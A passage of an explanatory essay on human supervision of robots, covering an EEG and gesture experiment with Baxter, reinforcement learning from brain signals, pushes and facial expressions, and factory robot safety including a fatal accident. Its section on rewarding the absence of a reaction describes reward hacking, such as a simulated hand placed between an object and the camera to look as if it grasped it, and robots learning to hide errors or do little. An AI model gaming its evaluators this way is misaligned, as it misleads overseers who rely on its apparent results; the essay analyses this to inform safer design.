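Baxter's first choice was correct in 69.5% of the 1,054 trials the team analysed, and its final choice in 97.3%, so the number of wrong targets fell from about 320 to about 28. DelPreto and colleagues say the remaining failures usually happened because the system had not detected a gesture.

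They had already removed the trials in which supervisors reported being distracted. That is reasonable in a test of signal decoding, but it excludes the failure that worried Bainbridge most. The supervisors also knew the right answer before Baxter moved. The 97.3% therefore describes what happens after an attentive person notices an error, and is little evidence of how often supervisors would notice one.

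The two channels performed very differently while the robot was running:

| | Brain signal | Wrist gesture |
|---|---|---|
| Information conveyed | Error or no error | Left or right |
| When the decoder was active | First 0.8 seconds of each movement | Continuously |
| Time to a result | About 0.8 seconds after the arm moved | About 1.1 seconds after the gesture began |
| Performance during supervision | 54% accuracy | 65.8% of left and 85.2% of right gestures identified |

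The gesture figures cover six supervisors and exclude the first, because the team had no video of that person's hands. DelPreto and colleagues' conference poster gives a combined rate of 73.8% for 573 gestures. The most common failure was missing gestures made in quick succession, since two could fall within the same 1.2-second window and neither would be alone in the middle of it. This is a problem for a system in which people scroll through options, because a target two places away requires two gestures.

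Recognition also varied between people. The system identified 28 of 31 left gestures from one supervisor but only 37 of 72 from another. The team suspects that left gestures were harder to identify because bending the wrist inwards allows a larger movement, and returning it to rest often involves more activity in the opposing muscles.

A supervisor could repeat a missed gesture, and the robot seldom reacted when nobody had gestured. There were 17 false detections in about 302 minutes, or one every 18 minutes, including periods between trials when people could shift in their seats. At that rate, there would be about 27 in an eight-hour shift. Each one could stop the robot and change its target, so the supervisor would have to notice and change the target back within 3.5 seconds or interrupt again later. Workers who handle tools or climb ladders would also use their forearm muscles much more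 than people sitting in a laboratory.

When the decoder detected an ErrP and the supervisor chose a new target, the trial lasted 8.2 seconds longer on average than one without intervention. When the decoder missed the error and the supervisor interrupted with a gesture, the extra time was 5.6 seconds. The 3.5-second wait for confirmation accounts for much of the extra time in both cases.

One likely reason the whole correction took longer in trials with a detected ErrP is that an interrupting gesture also began the correction, whereas after an ErrP the supervisor had to see that the robot had stopped and then start gesturing. The extra time was not necessarily dangerous, because the drill was standing still.

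### What the brain signal contributed

The EEG decoder was only 54% accurate. A decoder that never reported an error would have scored about 70%, because Baxter was usually right, but it would have been useless. The decoder's two neural networks had done better in tests on earlier recordings, each with an AUC of about 0.7. During the experiment, the ErrP's characteristic shape was hard to see even in the averaged signals. The possible reasons DelPreto and colleagues mention are the small amount of training data and the supervisors' closeness to the robot, whose motors can interfere with EEG. Interference could be worse in a factory, where people may be close to many more motors.

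MIT's publicity gave a different impression. MIT News reported the improvement from 70% to more than 97% but not the EEG decoder's accuracy. MIT CSAIL's *Supervising Robots with Muscle and Brain Signals* says that a person can "stop the robot immediately by just mentally evaluating its choices", but that was true of only about half the errors.

Neither paper compares the combined system with a gesture-only system or an ordinary button. Both describe "EMG-only" blocks, but in these the supervisors gestured when lights prompted them and did not control Baxter. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 28-point improvement came from the brain signal.

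DelPreto and colleagues describe the decoder as about equally good at recognizing errors and correct choices, so we can make a rough estimate by assuming it recognized 54% of each. In 1,000 trials, Baxter would choose wrongly 305 times. The decoder would catch 165 of these errors and miss 140. It would also stop the robot needlessly in 320 of the 695 correct trials. Tossing a coin would be only slightly worse, catching about 152 errors and causing about 348 needless stops.

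The 140 errors that the decoder missed come close to a test of gestures alone. Baxter's final choice was wrong in 27 of 1,000 trials. Even if all 27 failures came from those 140 errors, gestures corrected the other 113, or 81%. If gestures corrected 81% of all errors, a system without EEG would have reached about 94% accuracy. This estimate is pessimistic, because an undetected gesture could also prevent a correction after the decoder had stopped the robot. The brain signal therefore probably added no more than about 3 points of the 28-point gain.

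The main potential benefit of using brain signals was an earlier stop. An ErrP could stop the arm about 0.8 seconds after the arm began to move. A supervisor who followed the instruction to wait until then before gesturing could stop it with a gesture only after about 1.9 seconds. That extra second might matter if a drill were already touching metal, but it rarely did in this task because there was usually still time to correct the robot's choice with a gesture.

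Stopping the robot may also have helped for reasons unrelated to brain signals. Each stop lit up Baxter's current choice and gave the supervisor time to check it. A robot that paused for approval before every hole would have the same effect without electrodes, but would be slower.

### The missing button

A fair test would compare an ErrP decoder, gestures and a button, using the same people and the same robot. It would measure how often the robot ended up at the right target and how soon it stopped after an error. It should include long stretches without errors and keep the trials in which people were distracted.

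If supervisors with a thumb on a stop button reacted as quickly as the drivers in the simulated braking experiment, they would stop Baxter about as soon as a successful ErrP detection would, and far more reliably. Three more buttons, one for each target, would remove the scrolling and the 3.5-second wait.

Gestures make more sense where no button is within reach, or where there are too many commands to give each one a button. *Muscle signals can pilot a robot* (Gordon, 2020) describes DelPreto's later, more ambitious system, Conduct-A-Bot, which lets a person pilot a drone with muscle signals from wearable sensors. Piloting a drone this way is closer to steering a machine than to supervising one that acts on its own.

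People who can neither press a button nor move a wrist may have no other way to correct the decoder. In *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials*, the researchers deliberately interrupted a robot while people with spinal cord injuries were controlling it. If the decoder then detected no error-related potential, the robot stayed still for the rest of the trial. A missed signal was safe there because the robot had already stopped, whereas Baxter kept moving towards the wrong target unless somebody gestured.

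## Training robots from human reactions instead of commands

When an ErrP made Baxter switch targets, the correction affected only that trial, and Baxter picked at random again on the next. A robot that learns can use the same reaction to become less likely to repeat the action, so one reaction can prevent later errors, including some made when nobody is watching.

During training, a person still has to notice the error and judge it, but the machine doesn't have to respond before the error does harm, because the reaction only has to improve later attempts. The case for effortless feedback, however, is stronger in training, because pressing a button after every movement for an hour is tedious, while pressing one once in an emergency is easy.

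### Reactions as reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts it learns to choose the actions that bring the most total reward, including reward that arrives later. Engineers decide what earns reward, and might give a robot arm a point for delivering an object and take one away for a collision. This reward is sparse, meaning that most movements earn nothing. An arm that starts with random movements may never deliver the object, and so have no success to learn from. A person's reactions could fill the gap by marking individual movements as good or bad.

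Training can also average out a decoder's mistakes. Suppose the robot gets +1 when the decoder reports no error and −1 when it reports one. A correct action then earns 2 × specificity − 1 on average, and a wrong action earns 1 − 2 × sensitivity. The difference is

$$2\,(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)$$

which is positive whenever the two rates add up to more than 1. With both at 0.7, correct actions earn +0.4 on average and wrong ones −0.4, however rare the wrong ones are. The same decoder would ruin a reliable robot that switched its choice at every error verdict.

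A robot needs more repetitions to learn from a less accurate decoder. At 54%, the accuracy in the drilling experiment, it would need roughly 30 times as many to tell a right action from a wrong one as it would at 70%. This assumes that the decoder's mistakes are random. If false alarms tend to follow fast movements, more repetitions will only teach the robot to move slowly.

Researchers had tried this well before 2025. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews the early experiments, most of which used very simple tasks. In one, Chavarriaga and Millán had a program move towards a goal and made it less likely to repeat any move that provoked an ErrP. In another, Iturrate and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick the middle one of five objects. The arm received a reward of +1 when the decoder found no ErrP, and −0.5 or −1 when it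 found one, depending on how bad the error was.

Later studies showed that the benefit of ErrPs depends on decoder accuracy. When Akinola and colleagues trained a simulated robot to navigate, ErrPs generally helped if the decoder was more than 65% accurate. Results were mixed below that and worst near 60%. Wang and colleagues then had the robot request feedback only when its confidence in an action was low, and store only the feedback it could interpret with confidence. With both changes, even decoders that were 55% to 60% accurate improved learning.

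### A simulated arm and twelve recordings

Two 2025 studies from Korea University applied the method to a harder task. In July, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) trained a simulated arm to pick up a red can and carry it to a goal without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or a loaf of bread. In November, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* used a similar obstacle task and tested more carefully how much weight to give the brain signals.

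Both studies used the decoder's estimated probability of an error, $p$, instead of a yes-or-no verdict. In the November study, the arm's reward at each step was

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + w\,(0.5 - p)$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ rewards success and penalizes collisions, and $w$ is the weight of the brain signal. With $w = 0.3$, a movement that the decoder considers 90% likely to be an error costs the arm 0.12, and one that it considers 10% likely to be an error earns 0.12. If the decoder has no idea, $p$ is 0.5 and the brain signal adds nothing. The July study used $1 - p$ instead, so a bad movement earned less than a good one but never lost reward through the brain signal.

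The EEG came from a public dataset in which twelve people watched a real robot that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. For each person, the researchers trained a decoder on data from the other eleven and used it to train the arm. They repeated the training five times per person.

In July, Kim and colleagues compared this with two other rewards. The sparse reward covered only success and collisions, while the dense reward also told the arm how closely it was following an ideal path that the engineers had defined. Training lasted 150,000 steps, and the success rates developed as follows:

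| Reward | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| With brain signals | 2% | 17% | 39% |
| Dense | 6% | 25% | 54% |

Brain signals clearly helped a robot arm that otherwise learned almost nothing. The paper calls the 39% result with brain signals comparable to the 54% with the dense reward. This somewhat overstates the similarity, although results varied a lot within each condition.

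The November study trained the arm for 250,000 steps, and this time the sparse reward alone reached 22%:

| Weight of the brain signal | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

With the brain signal weighted at 0.3, the arm learned faster than with the sparse reward for nearly all twelve decoders. The evidence on safety is much weaker. The paper concludes that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but the average number of collisions rose at 0.1 and 0.2. The standard deviations range from 9 to 16 collisions, so a difference of 0.13 between the best weight and no brain signal is very weak evidence of an effect.

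The arm had the fewest collisions at a weight of 0.5, but it also succeeded least often at that setting. The researchers suggest that strong feedback made it overcautious, which might suit risky settings. However, an arm can also have few collisions because it does little of its task.

The best weight differed between the two studies. In the July study, 0.7 did better than 0.1 or 0.4, while in the November study, anything above 0.3 made the final result worse. The reward formulas and training lengths also differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but an engineer would have to find the right weight again for each new task.

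### Nobody watched the arm

The twelve participants never saw the simulated arm. Both studies replayed the participants' stored EEG while the arm trained. Suzie Kim's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, presents the July experiment again and leaves live EEG to future work.

Neither study explains how stored reactions were matched to movements of the arm. If the program replayed recordings without regard to the movement, the reward contained no information about it. If it replayed error recordings after bad movements, the simulation must already have contained some way of identifying bad movements. At best, the experiments show that an arm can learn from a known judgement after a brain and a decoder have added realistic noise to it, not that it can learn what an observer wants.

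This also undermines the July study's explanation of why the arm trained with brain signals took less direct paths than the one trained with the dense reward. Kim and colleagues say this is to be expected because the arm was meant to follow the user's preferences, such as keeping a comfortable distance from obstacles, but the people whose EEG was used had no opinion about the arm's distance from the lemon.

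A live experiment would be much harder to run. The decoder used two-second windows of EEG, so a person reacting separately to each of the 150,000 steps would need to watch for about 83 hours. Overlapping the windows would shorten this, but the program would then have to work out which of several movements had caused a reaction.

The observer's ErrP might also be least reliable early in training, when the arm has the most to learn. In the first third of training, the arm succeeded 2% of the time, so an observer would see almost nothing but failure. Poole and Lee note in their review that frequent errors change the ErrP and probably make it harder to decode.

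### Brain signals against key presses

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), the reactions came from people watching the task that the program had to learn. Five people watched moves in three simple computer games, at a rate of one move every 1.5 seconds.

For the maze game, people watched 10 or 20 complete runs before training began. A decoder labelled each move as right or wrong, and the researchers fitted a reward function to these labels. A program then learned the game from this reward and the game's own, and the researchers report that it learned 2.25 times as fast as without human feedback. They also tried collecting a reaction to every move during training, which took an average of about 2,070 reactions per person, compared with 506 when people watched the runs in advance. At 1.5 seconds per move, that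 is about 52 minutes of watching compared with 13.

Xu and colleagues also compared EEG feedback with deliberate key presses, which the MIT experiments did not do. They asked anonymous online workers to watch a program move through the maze and press one key for a correct move and another for a wrong one. With 1.5 seconds between moves, and excluding people who responded to fewer than half of the moves, the workers correctly labelled 74% of right moves and 53% of wrong ones, compared with 70% and 73% in the EEG experiment. When moves came every half second, the workers caught 22% of the wrong ones.

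This is evidence that reactions can work better than button presses, but the comparison favoured the EEG. The people wearing electrodes were in a laboratory, while the online workers were at their own computers, and a quarter of those workers were too inactive to be counted. The online workers also had to press a key for every move, whereas a supervisor only has to press a button when something is wrong. Their key presses for wrong moves took 0.54 seconds on average, less than the 0.8 seconds of EEG the decoder had to record. The comparison supports using brain signals to label a long series of actions more than it supports using them for an emergency stop.

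### Learning from a push

A supervisor standing next to a robot can also push it. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argue that robots should treat such a push as information about how to do the task. In their example, an arm carries a coffee mug too high above the table, and someone pushes it down. A conventional arm gives way to the push but returns to its original path as soon as the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing until the mug arrives.

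When a person pushes the robot to get the mug down, the push is an explicit command for the current movement because it is deliberate. But the person may be thinking only about that movement, so anything the robot infers from the push about the rest of the task is implicit feedback.

Bajcsy and colleagues describe the robot's objective as a weighted sum of features, such as the mug's height or its distance from a laptop. The robot knows the features but not how much each one matters to the person. When someone pushes, it takes the path it had planned and bends it smoothly in the direction of the push, which gives an estimate of the path the person wanted. It then updates its weights:

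$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\text{path wanted}) - \Phi(\text{path planned})\big)$$

Here $\theta$ contains the weights, $\Phi$ adds up each feature along a path, and $\alpha$ sets how much the robot learns from one push. In an invented example, the weight on height starts at 0, the planned path has a total height of 10, the bent path has 8, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The new weight is 0.1 × (8 − 10) = −0.2. Height now reduces the reward, so the robot plans a lower path for the rest of the journey. A second downward push would make the weight more negative.

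Ten people tested this with a real arm that carried a cup. In the three main tasks, the robot initially tilted the cup, lifted it too high or carried it over a laptop. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that only gave way and returned to its path. People used significantly less force on the learning robot and spent less time pushing it, and its paths were closer to the correct one.

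People rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the other robot. But they didn't find the learning robot any easier to predict. One participant said that with a hard enough push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode". A supervisor who can't tell what a robot has learned from the last correction will find it harder to notice when it has learned the wrong thing.

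The study's conditions were easier than those of real work. All the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers showed them the correct movement in advance. The robot also had to account for only two features, its speed and the one that was wrong in that task. A robot with twenty features would have to infer which of them a push was meant to correct. If a downward push also moves the cup away from the person, the update changes the weights for both height and distance, whether or not the person cared about distance.

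Later work addressed some of this. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) reduces what a robot learns unintentionally when people push it imprecisely. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that in tasks where people need several pushes, a robot loses information if it interprets each one separately. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combines pushes with demonstrations and with comparisons between movements.

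### Learning from faces

Reading facial expressions requires neither electrodes nor contact with the robot. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded people's faces as they watched a program perform a task imperfectly. The researchers trained a neural network to connect the expressions with details of the task, such as how much reward an event had earned. The network could then estimate reward from new expressions.

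The network could rank events in the original task from recorded expressions. It also used live expressions to improve a program's behaviour, which the 2025 EEG studies did not attempt. The researchers also transferred it to a different task, where it evaluated the movements of a robot handling objects. This transfer is important for industry because a good robot makes too few mistakes to provide the training data. However, the network evaluated finished movements, which is not yet the same as training a robot on the factory floor.

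Cui and colleagues say such feedback could improve a robot "at no cost to the human". Giving it may take no effort, but a camera that records a worker's face for a whole shift clearly reduces the worker's privacy. A worker who knows that the robot learns from grimaces may also start making them on purpose, which turns them into explicit commands. The two Korean studies cite EMPATHIC as an earlier example of implicit feedback, but they use only brain signals.

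### Are reactions choices?

Pushes, comparisons and button presses look very different, but a robot can interpret them with the same mathematics. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each as a choice that the person makes from a set of options, often without thinking of it as a choice. The model assumes people usually choose options that lead to good results by their own standards, but sometimes make mistakes. In its usual form, the probability that a person chooses option $c$ is

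$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta R(c')}}$$

where $R(c)$ is how good the result of that option is for the person and $\beta$ is how reliably they choose well. If there are two options and one is better by 1, the person picks it 50% of the time when $\beta$ is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3. The robot sees the choice and works backwards to the values of $R$ that would make it likely.

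A robot can interpret a push by comparing it with all the pushes the person could have made, including none. If someone pushes the mug down when they could have pushed it sideways or left it alone, the push is evidence that they care about its height. Bajcsy and colleagues used a model of this kind to derive their update rule. Switching a robot off is also informative, since the person could have let it continue.

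An ErrP is harder to describe this way. The formula can still be applied by treating "ErrP" and "no ErrP" as the two options and making an ErrP more likely as the robot's action gets worse, but the reasoning behind the formula no longer holds. A person pushes the mug down to lower it, so the robot can infer what the person wants from what the push achieves. People don't produce ErrPs to achieve anything, so researchers have to learn from data how reactions relate to good and bad actions, as Cui and colleagues did with faces.

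The model can still be useful as an approximation. Xu and colleagues assumed that people's ErrPs reflect a noisily rational opinion about which move is best. In tests on data from two people, a program trained on this assumption learned faster than one that fitted a neural network to the decoder's labels. The assumption was probably wrong about how brains work, but it made the program less sensitive to false labels.

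Brain signals can be a better fit when the person makes a real choice and the signal only communicates it. Poole and Lee describe an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which people watched two short clips of a program's behaviour and silently decided which they preferred. The computer then picked a clip at random, and an ErrP indicated that it had picked the one they hadn't chosen. The decoder was only 67% accurate on average, yet for most people the program learned almost as well as it did from explicit feedback. But people have to stop and compare clips, which makes the method much less effortless.

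### What a reaction leaves out

Suppose a robot carries a full cup too fast, tilts it and passes over a laptop. From an observer's ErrP, the robot could detect that something was wrong, but not which of the three. A push would usually provide more information because it has a direction, and a spoken "keep it upright" would identify the tilt as the problem. When operators take over the controls, they show the robot what to do instead, which provides another source of training data for robot fleets.

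Repetition can partly make up for this. If the reaction also follows slow movements with a tilted cup but not fast movements with an upright one, the robot can learn that tilting is the problem. But it has to tilt the cup many more times to find out, which is fine in a simulation but risks a spill around real laptops.

Timing adds to the ambiguity. Poole and Lee suggest that ErrPs could make it easier to link feedback to its cause, because they follow an error after a fairly constant delay. But some errors take time to recognize, and people may also react to a collision before it happens. A program that always attributes a reaction to the movement just before it will therefore sometimes pick the wrong movement.

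A reaction may also reflect surprise instead of disapproval. An efficient but unusual movement can startle an observer, while a mistake the robot makes every day may not. The P300, a well-known component of EEG, grows larger as events become rarer. Wirth and colleagues have used it as positive feedback when a simulated robot approached or reached its goal, so a strong brain response does not necessarily mean disapproval. A robot that loses reward whenever it surprises its supervisor may stick to familiar methods even when it has found a better one.

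Deliberate feedback depends on expectations too. According to the same review, MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's feedback changes with how well a program has been doing. People praise a mediocre action when it is an improvement, but criticize the same action once the program can do better. They also praise a good action less as it becomes routine. This feedback measures whether an action was better than expected, so a program that treats it as a fixed score will interpret it incorrectly. Reactions presumably depend on expectations at least as much, since observers don't consciously correct for what they expected.

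The decoder also cannot easily identify what the person is reacting to. A tool dropped across the room or an unexpected phone call may produce a response while the robot is doing nothing wrong. Poole and Lee suggest tracking the observer's gaze to check whether they were looking at the robot. That would remove some false alarms, but a supervisor can look at one robot while worrying about another.

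### Rewarding the absence of a reaction

The most serious ambiguity is what a missing reaction means. A program can treat the absence of an ErrP as no information or as approval, and many of the studies in Poole and Lee's review treated it as approval. This is reasonable in a laboratory, where people stare at the robot and know the right answer, but a factory supervisor may have been looking somewhere else.

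In the earlier example, a correct action earned +0.4 on average and an error that the supervisor noticed earned −0.4. An error that nobody notices produces no ErrP, so it earns +0.4, like a correct action. If the error also saves time or effort, the robot can learn to prefer it by trying things at random and repeating whatever brings more reward, without understanding what a supervisor is or intending to deceive one.

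In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. OpenAI, where some of the researchers worked, reported that in one task a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between it and the camera. This made it look as if the hand was holding the object, and the evaluators approved.

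These evaluators were giving explicit feedback and had ample opportunity to object, but they approved because they could not see the error. Reading their brain signals or faces would have produced the same approval. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped evaluators judge depth, which improved the first step of the intervention without changing the feedback channel.

A robot can also avoid reactions by doing very little. The 2025 arm with the fewest collisions and the lowest success rate may have learned to do this. In the maze experiment, the decoder recognized 77% of errors in which the program made a wrong move, but 72% of those in which it wrongly stayed put. This small gap may also encourage inaction, because a program trained on such signals is penalized slightly less often for failing to act than for acting badly.

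Positive feedback can create the opposite problem. With the November formula and a weight of 0.3, a movement with a 10% estimated chance of being an error earns 0.12, so 100 harmless movements earn 12. If finishing the task earned 10 points and ended the run (these figures are invented), the arm would score higher by making harmless movements than by delivering the can. Poole and Lee mention this kind of exploit as an argument for leaving out positive feedback, but people tend to give more praise than criticism, so the robot would lose a lot of information.

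### Checking reactions against other evidence

One remedy is to keep a task reward that doesn't depend on what the supervisor sees. Both 2025 studies did this, and a sensor that confirmed whether the object had left the table would have exposed the simulated hand. The remedy works as far as engineers can measure success. In a simulation the can's position is always available, but in a factory somebody has to install the sensor, and some faults, such as a weak joint inside a finished product, are hard to measure. There is also a trade-off, because the better the task reward, the less the robot needs human reactions. In the July study, the detailed reward that engineers had written worked best.

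Researchers disagree about how the weight given to human feedback should change during training. Xu and colleagues set it at $3e^{-n/80}$ after $n$ runs of the game, so it fell from 3 at the start to 1.1 after 80 runs and 0.15 after 240. The reactions speed up early learning, and the program eventually follows the game's own reward. This protects it against the decoder's mistakes and removes most of the incentive to hide errors. It also removes any preference that the task reward doesn't include, such as keeping a comfortable distance from people. Kim and colleagues propose starting with a low weight and raising it later, so that the robot explores freely before it adapts to human preferences. That would preserve those preferences, but the robot's incentive to avoid reactions would be strongest when it was most capable of avoiding them.

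A robot can also ask people what their reactions mean. Bajcsy and colleagues expected that a robot with many features would have to gather information actively to interpret a push. After an ambiguous push, it might ask whether the problem was the height of the cup or the laptop. Answering takes some effort, but much less than labeling every movement. Wang and colleagues' navigation robot, which asked for feedback only when it was unsure, shows that a few well-chosen questions can make up for a poor decoder. But questions don't help with an error the robot is confident about, and a robot that has received steady approval for only appearing to grasp objects has no reason to be unsure.

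Finally, the system could ask the supervisor to confirm a reaction before the robot learns from it. It would use reactions to pick out moments for review, and the supervisor would press a button to say whether the robot had been wrong. The supervisor could do this from a recording at the end of the shift. But a decoder that raises 300 false alarms in 1,000 actions, like the one in the sorting example, would leave a lot of clips to watch. The review would also miss every error that the supervisor hadn't noticed. To find those, the reviewer would have to check a random sample of the actions that provoked no reaction, preferably from a second camera angle.

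## Supervising robots on the factory floor

The people observing Baxter sat still and watched one robot make one choice at a time. Factory workers rarely do that. They load parts, change tools and answer alarms, and often learn of a robot's mistake because something has stopped. How fast they have to react depends mostly on whether a fence separates them from the robot.

### Behind the fence

In 2016 Ajin USA, a car-parts manufacturer in Cusseta, Alabama, assembled dashboards in a row of gated enclosures called cells, where robots picked up the pieces, welded them together and moved them on. Workers routinely went in to replace worn welding tips or wipe dust off the sensors that detect parts.

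While the gate is shut and everyone is outside, a robot that makes an error wastes parts and time but can't hit anyone. The supervisor has to notice that the line has stopped or that the welds are bad, and usually has minutes to respond, so buttons on a control panel are quick enough. Once somebody is inside, an arm that starts up may hit them in less than a second. That is too fast to rely on anyone's reactions, so an interlock disables the robots when the gate opens. Everyone who enters also hangs a personal padlock on the gate so that nobody can close it behind them. In the United States, these padlocks are part of a procedure called lockout/tagout.

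One simple way for people to stop a robot themselves is the emergency stop, a large button within easy reach. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires the stop to hold until someone deliberately releases the button, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Pressing the button takes one movement, which no decoder has to interpret. Even so, the Regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards and "not a substitute for them".

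The other is the three-position enabling switch, which technicians hold when they program or test a robot from inside the fence. The robot can move only while the switch is in its middle position. It stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person might do either. The switch needs no electrodes, and it is probably the closest thing in an ordinary factory to the involuntary channel that Rus had in mind.

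An enabling switch also fails more safely. The robot needs a continuous signal from the switch to keep moving, so it stops if the technician faints or drops the switch, whereas Baxter carried on if the decoder missed an error. But nobody wants to hold a switch for a whole shift, so it suits programming and repair better than routine production.

### The death in cell A900

On 18 June 2016 a sensor fault stopped a machine in one of Ajin's cells. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old operator who had worked there for about three months, went in to help. One of the robots started up and crushed her against another machine, and she died the next day.

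Ajin contested the resulting safety citations before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an independent US body. The judge's findings in OSHRC's *Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA* draw on 71 minutes of security-camera footage, which shows how the accident developed:

| Time in the footage | Event |
|---|---|
| 45:55 | Elsea walks past a supervisor and enters a cell without hanging a lock |
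| 50:05 | Another employee enters a cell without a lock |
| 50:29 | Elsea enters a second cell without a lock |
| 53:25 | A team leader does the same |
| 1:00:00 to 1:00:10 | Employees and supervisors gather at cell A900, then go in without locks |
| 1:00:54 | The supervisor whom Elsea had walked past follows them |
| 1:01:21 to 1:01:30 | Elsea enters A900, where a robot arm strikes her as she stands about half a metre from her supervisor |

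The supervisors could easily have noticed the missing locks, since they were standing next to people who hadn't used them. The intervention failed at the second step, which was to judge that the missing locks called for correction. Ajin's managers had been reading internal warnings about the practice since October 2014, when one email complained that some of them condoned it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* reports that the supervisors themselves twice entered a cell without following the procedure. People who regarded entering without a lock as normal would probably not have produced an ErrP.

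Everyone in the cell presumably recognized the danger once the arm moved, but none of them was at the control panel. A brain signal would have been faster than walking there, but the MIT decoder needed 0.8 seconds of EEG. In that time, an arm moving at a hypothetical 1 metre per second would travel 80 centimetres before starting to brake.

The effort of signalling to the machine may still have contributed to Elsea's death. Hanging a lock is in effect an explicit command to the machine to stay off. At Ajin, workers had to complete several steps at the control panel before hanging the lock, which is a lot of work just to wipe a sensor. Fewer people might have skipped an easier procedure.

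An even easier option was protection that didn't require workers to notice, judge or signal anything. Workers could reach some of Ajin's sensors from the front of a cell, where a light curtain protected them by detecting anyone who broke its beams and stopping the robot. The sensor that Elsea was trying to clear was out of reach from there and had no light curtain. Better coverage of the cell's interior could have protected her.

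Ajin pleaded guilty to wilfully violating a safety standard and admitted that the robot could not have started if workers had followed the lockout procedure. In the separate civil case, the judge upheld penalties of about $1.3 million (OSHA, *Administrative law judge affirms citations*, 2023). OSHRC later took up that decision for review (*ALJ Decision in Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*).

NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, from the US institute for workplace safety research, describes an older case that looks similar. An experienced die-cast operator entered a robot's railed-off area despite his training, as coworkers had seen him do before. This time a coworker found him already pinned, so there may have been nobody watching whose reaction a machine could have detected.

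### Beside the robot

Collaborative robots work with little or no fencing. A person sharing the space has to notice when the arm is about to touch them, often with only a fraction of a second to spare and while looking at something else. Factories therefore usually rely on a sensor that detects the person.

In February 2025, ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots (ISO, 2025). In IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Matthias Umbreit, a member of the standards committee, explains that the standard's second part now covers three ways for people and robots to share a workspace.

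In hand guiding, a person leads the robot's arm by hand. This is an explicit command, but it takes little more effort than pointing, and the person can correct the movement as they go. Ordinary hand guiding only requires the arm to follow, whereas Bajcsy and colleagues' robot learned from such contact.

Power and force limiting lets the robot touch people but restricts how hard. The standard distinguishes between contact that traps a hand and contact that pushes an arm aside. It also limits pressure, which matters most at sharp edges, and force, which matters more when a large surface hits someone.

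Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot as a person approaches. The robot has to begin stopping while they are still far enough apart. A simplified formula for that distance is

$$S = v_p\,(t_r + t_b) + v_r\,t_r + d_b + m$$

where $v_p$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, $t_r$ is the system's reaction time, $t_b$ is the braking time, $d_b$ is the distance the robot covers while braking, and $m$ is a margin for measurement errors and outstretched arms.

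Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, a value engineers commonly use, while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The scanner and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.4 seconds. During those 0.5 seconds the person covers 0.8 metres. The robot covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 metres while braking. With a margin of 0.3 metres, the scanner has to detect the person at least 1.4 metres away.

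The table compares this with a slower robot and with a decoder that needs 0.8 seconds. All figures are invented except the walking speed, the 250 millimetres per second and the decoder's 0.8 seconds.

| | Reaction | Braking | Person covers | Robot covers | Distance needed, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, robot at 1 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 0.80 m | 0.30 m | 1.40 m |
| Scanner, robot at 0.25 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.32 m | 0.04 m | 0.66 m |
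| ErrP decoder, robot at 1 m/s | 0.8 s | 0.4 s | 1.92 m | 1.00 m | 3.22 m |

A designer could therefore have the robot start slowing down when somebody is about 1.6 metres away and stop only if they come within 0.66 metres. The robot would slow to 0.25 metres per second, the maximum that ISO 10218-2 permits for its reduced-speed function.

The decoder more than doubles the distance, and this estimate favours the decoder because it assumes that the person sees the problem immediately and that their brain signal needs no further processing. A factory that used it instead of the scanner would need to keep people more than 3 metres from the robot, which largely defeats the purpose of a shared workspace.

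### What a safety function has to prove

A safety function reduces a risk, and its failure could put people in danger, so engineers have to show how rarely it fails. They grade it by performance level (PL), from a to e. PL c requires an average probability of dangerous failure below 3 in a million per hour, and PL d requires one below 1 in a million per hour.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required PL d. The new edition assigns a default to each function, from which designers may depart after a more extensive risk assessment:

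| Function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous functions when a person presses the button | PL c |
| Protective stop | Stops the hazardous functions that a protective device controls | PL d |
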